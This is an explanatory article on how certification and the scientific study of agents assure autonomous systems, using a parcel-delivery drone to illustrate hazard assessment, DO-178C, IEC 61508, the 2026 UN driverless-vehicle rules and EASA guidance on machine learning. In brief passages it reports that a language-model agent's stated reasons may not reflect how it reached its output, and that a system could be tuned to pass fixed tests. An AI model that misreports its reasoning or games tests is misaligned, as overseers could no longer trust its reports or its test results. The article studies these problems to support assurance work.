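# How certification and the scientific study of agents divide the work of assuring autonomous systems

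## What does it mean to assure an autonomous system?

An autonomous system makes decisions and acts on them without continuous human supervision. Driverless trains, self-driving cars, automated trading programs and some uncrewed aircraft do this to different degrees. Assuring such a system means giving people justified confidence that it has the properties its makers claim, above all safety. Two kinds of work contribute to this. Engineers and regulators carry out certification, which ends in a decision that the system may operate. Researchers in computer science, robotics and, more recently, the behavioural sciences study agents, the decision-making software inside these systems, to learn how they behave and what can be proved about them. *Assured Autonomy Survey* (Rouff and Watkins, 2022) treats proof, testing, monitoring and certification as one field, although the people who do the work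 often have different training and aims.

### The delivery aircraft

One example of an autonomous system is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries parcels from a depot to a customer's neighbourhood. It has to keep clear of other aircraft on the way, and before landing it has to get a slot from a landing-site service, a separate program that allots times on a shared pad. Nobody steers the aircraft, but one person at the depot watches a dozen of them on a screen and can order any of them home.

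Aircraft of roughly this sort are already in commercial use. In August, *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities* (Gunn, 2026) reported that Amazon was extending its drone service to nearly 500 cities across the United States. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has until 7 December 2026 to issue rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, but the rules were still under federal review on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

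*Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines an autonomous system as one that makes its own decisions and acts on them without external supervision and control. It adds that the boundary is blurred, since a robot may plan its own path while a remote controller sets the destination. European Union law defines an "autonomous operation" more narrowly, as one in which the remote pilot is unable to intervene (EUR-Lex, 2025). The delivery aircraft's flights are not autonomous by that definition, because someone can recall the aircraft, even though its software makes every decision on a normal flight. The paper's wider definition is more useful for assurance, because a person watching twelve aircraft may not overrule one of them in time.

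The software that makes the decisions is the agent. Fisher and colleagues use the word for software that can decide or act independently while balancing long-term objectives against the need to respond to changes around it. Throughout the flight, the aircraft's agent works towards delivering the parcel, but it also has to turn when a helicopter appears. If the landing-site service makes its own decisions in the same way, it is an agent too, and the two form a multi-agent system.

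The other basic terms are regulation, standard and certification. A regulation is a rule, policy or law that a recognised authority issues to make systems safe in their design and operation. One example is the right-of-way rule for aircraft, which the FAA proposes to change. As Ryan explains, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would in some circumstances have to give way to drones. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, and flights over the most densely populated areas. A standard is a document, usually written by a panel of experts, that guides an applicant in proving compliance. Certification is the determination, by an authorised or independent body, that a system complies.

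Regulations and standards leave a lot to human interpretation, so engineers also need a specification of what the system must and must not do, and under which conditions. For the delivery aircraft, one requirement might be "stay at least 150 metres from every other aircraft in flight". Verification means checking that the aircraft meets this requirement, while validation means checking that the requirement, and any model the engineers used, fit the real need and the real world.

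The right-of-way proposal shows how a system can pass the first check and fail the second. Suppose the engineers assume that every crewed aircraft without a transmitter will give way, as the law would require. Their agent then holds its course in such encounters and meets its specification in every simulation. But a pilot may not see a small parcel drone and so may not give way, and the two aircraft could collide even though the verification was sound. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026, and a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Mathematical methods such as model checking, an automatic search of all the behaviours of a system model, call for the same caution because a model is always a simplification.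 Fisher and colleagues therefore advise validating such results against the actual environment.

Assurance is the justified confidence that results from this work. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, the computer scientist Rushby (2007) separates uncertainty about whether the system will fail from uncertainty about whether the assurance process worked. For example, an engineer might have 95% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. The failure rate describes the system, and the 95% describes how far to trust the people and methods that produced that rate. More flight hours do not automatically increase that trust.

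### A decision and a finding

Fisher and colleagues call certification a "legal, rather than scientific" assessment. Certifiers still use evidence. Rushby describes certification as a judgement on claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. A safety case is a document that sets out all three. Certification is legal because it ends with someone in authority deciding, for example, whether an aircraft may fly in a given place. The decision can be yes, no, or yes with conditions.

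Such an answer is deliberately narrow. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that the FAA certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It approves software as part of a complete aircraft or engine, so a manufacturer cannot have a flight-control program certified once and then install it anywhere. Under European rules for crewed aircraft, reproduced by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2018), a type certificate applies to a design, and changes to that design must also be certified. On the same principle, the original answer is no longer enough if the delivery aircraft's camera is replaced.

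A researcher would put a different question: "when do agents of this kind misjudge a conflict?" (A conflict, in air traffic, is a pair of flight paths that would bring two aircraft too close together.) The answer might be an experimental result, for instance that misjudgements become more common as the other aircraft's closing speed rises. Or it might be a theorem. Take two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined speed *v*, and let *T* be the time the agent needs to detect the other aircraft, choose a manoeuvre and get out of the way. If the gap may shrink at the full closing speed during all of that time, then to preserve a distance *d* the agent must detect the other aircraft at a range *R* of at least

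*R* = *vT* + *d*.

If the closing speed is 70 metres per second and an aircraft needs 15 seconds to react and must keep 150 metres of separation, the required detection range is 1,200 metres. The same range applies to every aircraft that satisfies these assumptions, whoever built it.

But a certifier cannot use it alone to decide whether to approve anything. The certifier needs evidence about whether this particular camera can detect a helicopter at 1,200 metres in the weather the operator proposes to fly in. The 150 metres did not come from the theorem either. Experiments can show how the risk of collision changes with distance, but somebody still has to decide how much risk the people in the helicopter should bear.

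Proof is only one part of the scientific side. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue for a behavioural science of artificial agents, modelled on psychology and the study of animals. It would ask what an agent does, when and why it does it, and how its behaviour would change under other conditions. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) proposes a similar programme, emphasising what agents do in practice over what their designers intended. Cherep and colleagues distinguish this work from formal verification, which establishes properties under assumptions fixed in advance, and from benchmarking, which compares scores on fixed tasks. Their main objection to scores is that agents can behave differently and still score the same. Two delivery aircraft might each complete a thousand flights without coming too close to anyone, one because it turns early and the other because the traffic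 kept moving out of its way. A regulator who saw only the totals would have no reason to prefer the first, even though the difference would matter in busier airspace.

Certification and scientific study differ mainly in whether they emphasize decisions or findings. Engineers preparing an aircraft for certification routinely run experiments, such as flight tests, and researchers who want to prove something about an agent must first write a specification to prove it against. Rushby goes further and argues for a "science of certification". In his account, certification and formal verification share a conceptual basis because both require considering every circumstance that can arise between a system and its surroundings and showing that none is unacceptable. This is a fair objection to drawing a sharp line between certification and science, but it concerns how certifiers should reason. Even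 with a fully scientific argument about the delivery aircraft, an authority would still have to decide which risks are acceptable and take responsibility for the approval.

### Three kinds of agent

How much evidence either side can gather depends heavily on how the agent was made. The delivery aircraft could carry three kinds of agent, and might well carry all three at once.

A programmed agent follows goals and rules that people wrote down. In the type that Fisher and colleagues call a rational agent, the program is organised around beliefs, goals and intentions, all used as technical terms. A belief, for example, is a stored statement such as "there is an aircraft ahead, on the left". Because the rules are explicit, an analyst can inspect them and sometimes prove things about them. Fisher and colleagues cite researchers who formally verified the decision-making agent of an uncrewed aircraft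 against a subset of the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules that human pilots have to know.

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training. It might turn camera images directly into steering commands, with no written rules for anyone to check. Its performance is easy to measure, but the results can be misleading. Cherep and colleagues recount a 2021 study by Seyde and colleagues in which a controller could only switch its outputs fully on or fully off. It scored as well as conventional controllers on standard simulated tasks, but that style of control can cause damage when used on a physical machine.

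Current certification, as Fisher and colleagues describe it, often assumes that engineers can identify a finite set of hazards in advance and that this set stays the same for the life of the system. This is a problem for controllers that keep learning after deployment, because even their designers cannot predict their behaviour with certainty. Freezing the controller before approval prevents changes in the software from altering the set of hazards, but it does not make the training easier to understand.

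A language-model agent makes decisions using a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and can call tools such as a booking system or a map. On the delivery aircraft, it might exchange messages with the landing-site service and decide what to do if the service offers a slot ten minutes late. Cherep and colleagues say that the behaviour of such agents "cannot be exhaustively predicted from their design", so researchers must learn it by observing the agents, changing their circumstances and interpreting the results. They also judge that behavioural tests are least developed for these agents, whose tasks and possible actions are the broadest and least well specified.

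### Level, scope and reasons

Autonomy also varies in degree. Fisher and colleagues use seven levels, adapted from a scale for road vehicles by the engineering body SAE International.

| Level of autonomy | Division of work between system and operator |
|---|---|
| None | The operator does everything. |
| Low | The system does straightforward but non-trivial tasks alone, with nobody poised to take over. |
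| Assistance | The system helps; the operator keeps some control or stands ready to take it back. |
| Partial | The system has full control; the operator watches and must be ready to intervene immediately. |
| Conditional | The system has full control during specified tasks; the operator may look away but must step in on request. |
| High | The system performs all planned functions under certain circumstances, for example within one area; the operator may leave it alone. |
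| Full | The system performs all its intended tasks and never needs a human. |

The delivery aircraft is at the conditional level if its agent may call on the person at the depot for help, and at the high level if that person can safely ignore it within its approved area. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant and allowed to operate. This domain is important at the high level because the claim that the aircraft is safe to leave alone covers only certain places and certain weather.

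A system's scope is how much it does for itself, which is separate from its level of autonomy. An aircraft that only flies a given route and avoids traffic has a narrower scope than one that also arranges its own landing slots and reorders its deliveries. Fisher and colleagues note that widening the scope can lower the level of autonomy, because the added tasks may include some that the system cannot yet do alone. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner achieves a high level of autonomy partly because its scope is low. This suggests that an applicant could leave the landing slots to a human dispatcher and have less to specify and check before the aircraft may fly unattended.

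Whatever the level, a certifier may need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. It may be wrong about the limit, or it may have calculated that speeding for a moment is the best or only way to avoid an accident. German law, as they report it, would not excuse the second car, because a driver may not endanger one person even to save another. Even when the reason doesn't affect the verdict, it affects the repair. The first car needs better information about speed limits, while the second needs a different rule for emergencies or a change in the law to allow an exception. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) similarly argues that the source of an AI agent's behaviour should guide the choice between constraining its outputs, redesigning the setting in which it works and repairing the underlying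 model.

Finding the reason is much easier for some agents than for others. If a programmed agent takes the delivery aircraft into closed airspace, an investigator with a good log can look up which belief and which rule produced the turn. A learned controller stores no explicit beliefs or rules, so the investigator has to rerun the encounter, changing one thing at a time, to see when the turn disappears. A language-model agent will give a reason if asked, but Cherep and colleagues cite evidence that even plausible explanations may not reflect the reasoning that produced the output, so an investigator would have to test the explanation with reruns too.

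## How does a certifier decide that a system may operate?

A certifier starts from the harm that a failure could do. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, lists the ways the system could fail and rates the severity of each. Regulations and guidance set how often a failure of each severity may happen. The applicant has to do more work, and document more of it, on the parts that could cause the worst failures. Engineers developed this method for machines whose failures they could list before anyone used them. It remains the basis for approving aircraft and industrial equipment, and much of the dispute about autonomous systems concerns how far it applies to them.

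### From a hazard to an assurance level

For large aeroplanes, the first step is a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped, was performed incorrectly or was performed at the wrong time. For the delivery aircraft, they might start with the function "detect other aircraft". If the camera fails and the software detects the fault, the aircraft can fly home and a parcel arrives late. If the fault goes undetected, the aircraft may keep flying towards a helicopter. These are two failure conditions of the same function, and they need different ratings.

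The second step is to place each condition in one of five severity categories, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". A catastrophic condition usually means several deaths and the loss of the aircraft. The third step is to set a tolerable rate for each category. For a catastrophic condition in a large aeroplane, that rate is about one per billion flight hours.

The European guidance on large aeroplanes explains where the figure came from. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and roughly one in ten of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems. New designs were to do no worse, which left one serious accident per ten million hours for all system failures together. The regulators then assumed, "arbitrarily" in the guidance's own word, that an aeroplane has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and they divided the allowance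 equally:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The target therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. Authorities also choose how strict to make it. FAA guidance for the simplest single-engine aeroplanes accepted a rate a thousand times higher, one per million hours, partly because stricter demands would have kept useful safety equipment out of cheap aircraft. An authority could choose a different figure for a parcel drone with nobody on board, although the strict target would better protect the people in the helicopter.

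In the fourth step, the severity determines an assurance level, which sets how much care the developers must take. For aircraft software, the levels come from DO-178C, a standard written jointly by the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. Fisher and colleagues describe compliance with it as the primary means of getting software approved for civil aircraft. Each level has a set of objectives, some of which require independence, meaning that someone other than the author of the code or document must check it.

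| Worst effect of the failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour, large aeroplanes | DO-178C software level | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | 0 | 0 |

One typical objective is that every software requirement traces back to a requirement on the system the software serves. The fifth step is to carry out the activities that meet the objectives and to keep the records. The testing requirements become stricter from level C to level A. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own.

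Suppose the delivery aircraft's agent contains the rule "turn if the other aircraft is ahead, and is either closing or nearer than 1,200 metres". Two tests are enough for level B, for instance one in which all three conditions hold and one in which none does. But if a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the software would pass both. Level A needs at least four tests, such as these:

| Other aircraft ahead? | Closing? | Nearer than 1,200 m? | Correct response |
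|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Hold course |
| Yes | Yes | No | Turn |
| Yes | No | Yes | Turn |
| No | Yes | No | Hold course |

The faulty program would hold its course in the second and third tests, where it should turn, so the tests would reveal the mistake.

The sixth step is the authority's review. The applicant first submits a plan for meeting the objectives, and at the end submits a summary that includes any deviations and known defects. FAA reviewers have traditionally examined software at four points: when the plans are ready, during development, during verification and at the end. They sample the records because there are too many to read in full. The FAA also authorises some of the manufacturers' own employees to make findings on its behalf, so an "independent" reviewer can work for the same company as the developers.

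Outside aviation, the most influential standard of this type is IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electrical and electronic control systems. Carmakers use ISO 26262, which Fisher and colleagues describe as an adaptation of it. IEC 61508 grades a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, by safety integrity level (SIL), with level 4 the strictest. The failure limit for each level is given in one of two units, depending on how often the function has to act.

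| Level | Function needed at most once a year: average probability of dangerous failure each time | Function needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A landing site might have a barrier that closes the pad when somebody walks onto it. If that happens less than once a year, a barrier that misses one intruder in 500 falls within the range for SIL 2. If people stray onto the pad every week, the engineers would have to use the right-hand column and state a failure rate per hour.

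### Why process evidence stands in for a failure rate

An aircraft maker can estimate how often a pump will fail, because pumps wear out and engineers have seen many do so. Software, which does not wear out, fails when circumstances expose a mistake by its developers, and it will normally fail again when the same circumstances return. Testers could in principle measure how often that happens, but a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm the strictest target by flying one aircraft.

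DO-178C therefore calls for evidence about how the developers worked. Under the standard, a software level does not imply a failure rate, and engineers may not enter 10⁻⁹ for a level A program when calculating a whole system's failure rate. IEC 61508 similarly has engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures and compare it with the SIL figures, but for software they follow lists of recommended techniques that get longer and stricter as the level rises. According to Fisher and colleagues, the standard recommends formal methods (mathematical specification and proof) at every level except the lowest.

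In both cases the certifier infers that developers who check more thoroughly leave fewer dangerous mistakes. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has established how many fewer. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report for the US National Research Council, Jackson, Thomas and Millett observed that there was little hard evidence about which development methods produce dependable software. They wanted developers to state explicitly what a system could be relied upon to do and to argue from evidence that it would. Following a good process would support that argument but could not replace it. Rushby similarly complains that certification by standard leaves the argument from evidence to safety largely unstated. A developer who wants to replace one of the 71 objectives with a newer technique cannot easily show that the replacement is as good, because the standard does not fully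 state what the original was supposed to contribute.

It is very hard to find a fatal airliner crash in which level A software departed from its requirements. Defenders of DO-178C can cite this record, but it does not show how much the standard contributed, because the same aircraft also had backup systems, cautious designs and experienced developers.

The method is weaker when an early step contains a mistake. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to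 the many simultaneous alerts that a faulty sensor would set off. The software met its requirements, so testing the code more thoroughly against them would not have exposed the mistaken assumption about pilots.

### Hazards that nobody can list in advance

The 737 MAX was a conventional aircraft, and its makers could have found the hazard with better information about pilots. Autonomous systems pose a more fundamental problem for the method because it assumes, as Fisher and colleagues describe, that hazards are finite, known beforehand and unchanging.

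The delivery aircraft gives reasons to doubt each one. Its surroundings include kites, cranes, birds of prey, other companies' drones and children who throw things, and any list of them will stop at an arbitrary point. Even if the list were finite in principle, engineers might only discover some items in service, such as a low winter sun that reflects off a particular glass roof and hides a helicopter from the camera. The set can also change when the aircraft has not. If a competitor opens a second landing site across the road, the aircraft has to deal with traffic that did not exist when the engineers made their assessment.

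A component that continues to learn makes the method even harder to apply. Engineers who do not know what the component might do cannot rate the severity of its failures, and the later steps depend on those ratings.

Fisher and colleagues consider a certifier who derives a model of a system from logs of its behaviour, such as records of past flights, and checks the model against the rules. The result would cover only the runs in the logs. They also note that, with a few recent exceptions, the standards they reviewed hardly considered autonomy. They warn that authorities would stifle the use of autonomous systems in all but the most static environments if they simply kept the old assumptions.

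Authorities can respond by restricting the conditions in which the system may operate, so that the old assumptions come closer to being true, or by prohibiting learning after approval. They can also ask the manufacturer for an argument that the system is safe instead of a completed checklist, and require the manufacturer to keep looking for hazards once the system is in use. Road regulators have relied mainly on safety arguments and monitoring, while aviation regulators have placed much more weight on the restrictions.

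### Driverless vehicles and the safety case

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN body that harmonises vehicle rules, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions. A UN Regulation is for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale and recognise one another's approvals, such as EU members and Japan. A Global Technical Regulation is for countries with other systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

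According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a manufacturer must first have an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from the first design to the last vehicle on the road. It must then demonstrate the vehicle's driving in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads, and show that the simulation is credible. The system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a safety case must bring this evidence together and demonstrate that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and report on their performance, using data that each vehicle records.

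Some of this resembles the classical method, in that an audit of a safety management system is process evidence. The main difference is the lack of a fixed threshold. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, points out that the rules do not prescribe a single performance metric. In the official record of WP.29's March session, excerpted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the regulations rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

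This is a sensible response to an endless list of hazards, because a manufacturer could train its vehicle to pass any fixed set of tests. The same collection of records shows that the drafters faced the problem of the endless list in May, when an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether this change would require vehicles to respond to insects. They put the question off until July.

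This flexibility requires the assessor to exercise much more judgement. Under draft guidance on the rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a manufacturer can argue that its tests cover enough ground by referring to the operating environment, the vehicle's driving skills, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. According to a footnote, however, none of these alone can robustly document coverage. The assessor may run confirmatory tests, chosen partly from the claims in the safety case, inside, at the edge of or outside the vehicle's operational design domain. If the vehicle collides with something during the manufacturer's road tests, the manufacturer must analyse the root cause and, if the driving system contributed, show before approval how it has dealt with that cause.

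The guidance is less definite about sample sizes. The European Commission proposed revising the guidance on tests of how a system brings the vehicle to a safer state when it can no longer drive. It suggested removing references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, and instead asking the manufacturer to justify its choice of scenarios. Another Commission proposal, however, encourages manufacturers to calculate how many participants they need for tests with people, and adds that the participants should not all be engineers. Two competent assessors could read such guidance and still disagree about whether a manufacturer had done enough.

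The disagreement would have consequences across borders, since a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in others under the UN Regulation. In January, according to the GlobalAutoRegs records, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to an authority that receives another authority's approval. The British representative answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants it. Small countries therefore need not rebuild the expertise of large ones, but a weak assessment in one country could put inadequately checked vehicles on the roads of many others.

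The rules will also change. Before the vote, the drafting group had listed remote assistance, in-service monitoring and the safety case requirements among the subjects for further work. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations as well as motor sport, welcomed the adoption in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called it the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

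China supported the UN rules, but at the January session its representative described a national regulation that builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions to suit the Chinese regulatory system. More detailed rules make it easier for assessors to justify a refusal and for manufacturers to know what they have to pass. They also bring back some of the weakness of fixed tests, because a manufacturer may concentrate on the situations that the rules describe.

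A European dispute over Tesla's driver assistance concerned the same choice between detailed rules and an overall argument. The company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch it at all times, so it falls under an older UN regulation on driver assistance that spells out many permitted behaviours. In November 2025, while the Dutch vehicle authority RDW was assessing the system, Tesla said publicly that some of the rules were outdated and that changing the system to obey them would make it less safe. It planned to show compliance where it could and seek an exemption for the rest. EU law allows such exemptions for new technology, but the manufacturer must supply test results showing at least equivalent safety. Tesla also announced that RDW had committed to approving the system in February 2026. RDW replied that it expected Tesla to demonstrate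 compliance by February, and that it remained to be seen whether the company would succeed.

The comparison with the UN rules is a little odd, because a system with a human supervisor had to follow detailed rules about when it could change lanes, while the makers of a driverless system may argue their whole case from the evidence. Tesla's complaint about outdated rules therefore has some merit. But the exemption already let Tesla make an overall argument, and the company would still have had to prove equivalent safety.

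### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation authorities have kept more of the classical method and tried to extend it to machine learning. The first difficulty is traceability. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that conventional certification relies on engineers being able to trace source code to the functions it serves. In a trained model, an algorithm sets the details of the design, often as millions of numbers, and nobody can identify which ones implement "detect helicopters". A developer could therefore test every line of the program that runs the model and learn very little about which objects the model will miss.

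The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) responds with "learning assurance", set out in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The term covers all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (perform adequately on new data) and be robust (still work under disturbance).

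Conventional development follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down one side from requirements to code, then up the other from tests of small parts to tests of the whole. EASA's process for learned components is W-shaped because it verifies the component twice, first as a trained model and then as software on the aircraft's own computer. For the delivery aircraft's helicopter detector, the process would go roughly as follows.

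1. **Requirements.** The engineers state what the detector must achieve, for example finding a helicopter at 1,200 metres. They also define its operational design domain in more detail than usual, including brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes in the camera. Experts then review whether the ranges are complete and correct.
2. **Data.** The team collects and labels images that represent those conditions, and records where each one came from. It needs three separate sets: one to train the model, one to tune it and one to test it at the end. Confusingly, data scientists call the second a "validation" set, although it has little to do with validation in the certifier's sense.
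3. **Training and first verification.** The developers train the model and check its performance on images that it has not encountered.
4. **Implementation and second verification.** They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and check it again, since the conversion may change its answers.
5. **Return to the requirements.** They verify the data and the learning process once more, and test the finished detector as part of the aircraft.

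The stages below the requirements can repeat many times. If the detector does badly in rain, the team might collect more rainy images or narrow the permitted flying conditions to exclude rain.

Much of this is again process evidence, but about data rather than code. EASA, for instance, allows developers to remove outliers, depending on the effect on data quality. A team that discards every photograph in which a tree half hides the helicopter may improve its test score but produce a worse detector. Learning assurance also returns to measuring performance, which DO-178C does not require for ordinary software. The committee's presentation even describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A detector will miss some helicopters, so the certifier has to know how many and decide whether the rest of the aircraft can compensate.

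EASA classifies applications by how authority is divided between the software and the person using it. At level 1, the software assists, but the person decides and acts. At level 2, the software can select and carry out actions, while the person keeps full oversight and can override them. At level 3, the software has full authority, though a person may still monitor it remotely (level 3A) or play no part (level 3B). EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a level 0 for software that processes information with no link to decisions. The delivery aircraft belongs at level 3A because the person at the depot can order it home.

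The severity of a failure is separate from this scale, and it limits what EASA will accept. Under Issue 02, the agency will not initially consider components trained on labelled examples if they contain anything at software level A or B. For components trained on unlabelled data, the most critical level it will accept is D. If a missed helicopter counts as catastrophic and the camera is the only means of detection, the detector would need level A and could not be approved. The engineers might add an independent conventional sensor so that a failure of the camera alone has milder effects, but they would have to show that the two do not fail together, for example in the same fog.

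Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA on a second restriction, that safety-related components may not learn while in operation. This deals directly with Fisher and colleagues' third assumption. Developers can train an improved version on the ground, but must introduce it through a controlled and documented change. New hazards can still appear around the aircraft, so the operator must also monitor its performance in service.

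EASA is now turning this guidance into regulation. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal is meant to respond to the requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act while maintaining the current level of safety in aviation. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, so it does not cover the delivery aircraft, which flies itself. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

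The closest thing to guidance for it is Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA published as a proposal on 3 June 2026. It extends the framework to level 3 and to two more techniques: symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and called it the last concept paper planned under its current programme.

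The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that might grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such settings because nobody can follow their decisions. Some of this reflects its members' interests, but the objection to opacity does not depend on them. An investigator who cannot find out why a detector missed a helicopter will struggle to prevent it from happening again. EASA also asks for explanations that suit developers, investigators and users, though it acknowledges in its concept paper that current technology may not meet some of the paper's objectives.

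The timetable for the higher levels is also uncertain. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals of level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, and none of level 3B systems until 2050. Small drones may not have to wait that long, because many of them need no type certificate under EU rules. Their operators instead apply for an authorisation based on a risk assessment of the planned flights.

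Manufacturers also need an agreed way to show that they comply. ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983, is meant to provide one. EUROCAE (2026) calls it the first international standard to establish industrial best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. In August 2025 the joint committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The page of the responsible working group, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

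The first edition will be narrow. The 2025 draft applied to crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only to models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and only up to software level C. For aircraft, this level limit matches the one in EASA's Issue 02. For air traffic control software, the draft went one level higher than EASA would accept, so a manufacturer of ground equipment might follow the standard and still not satisfy EASA.

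*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report that the US transport department's repository dates to June 2026, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence, even though collision avoidance is among their promising uses. The new standard would offer the delivery aircraft a route to certification for a helicopter detector trained on labelled photographs, provided that the detector's failure alone could cause no worse than "major" harm. It would not yet cover a controller that had learnt to avoid traffic through reinforcement learning, by trial and error in a simulator. The joint committee said in 2025 that a second edition would cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning. EUROCAE aims to publish a report in mid-2027 on what the standard lacks for that technique.

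## Where do the requirements come from, and what can they express?

A certifier checks a system against its requirements, so a mistake in the requirements can survive every later check. When software replaces a person, the rules that person had to follow are an obvious but incomplete source of requirements. The delivery aircraft could take its requirements from the rules for pilots, and a driverless car from the traffic code, but those rules were written for trained adults and leave out most of what a trained adult would do anyway.

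### What the rules leave out

Fisher and colleagues point out that engineers have rarely specified the human part of a system. Engineers assume that a qualified pilot or driver will behave professionally, and they never write down what that involves. When software takes over the job, its specification therefore has a gap. For instance, no rule requires pilots to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because a pilot would notice losing one. Software without such a check might go on choosing manoeuvres that need both. Fisher and colleagues also mention a real case in which an exploding engine set off a mass of seemingly unrelated alerts, and the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

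Nobody writes a rule against pilots crashing on purpose, because pilots want to live. Software has no such motive unless somebody supplies a substitute, so its developers have to state even the most obvious prohibitions.

Existing rules are often vague. Under the UK Highway Code, a driver who has overtaken should return to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. Learners find out from an instructor roughly how many metres to leave before moving back, and an examiner checks that their judgement matches other drivers'. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, observe that replacing "pilot" with "autonomous system" throughout the rules would leave them just as ambiguous.

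### From a licence to a list of requirements

For jobs that people need a licence to do, Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from the licensing process, which shows what the authorities consider important in the job. Engineers can go through the process item by item and ask how to assess each quality in software.

Where a pilot has to demonstrate a physical skill, such as making fine adjustments during landing, engineers can test the software's sensors and controls in simulation. Knowledge is harder to assess, because a program could memorise every answer in the written exam without being able to apply any of them. Engineers should therefore test the software in situations where the knowledge affects what it should do, or prove that it always acts on that knowledge. For example, if the authorities close the airspace around a football ground for an evening, engineers can test whether a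 delivery aircraft with the notice in its memory flies around the ground. Licensing can also cover ethical judgement, such as which rule to put first when two conflict. If the software contains explicit rules for making these judgements, engineers can verify them. Otherwise, they have to test the software on cases that require such judgements.

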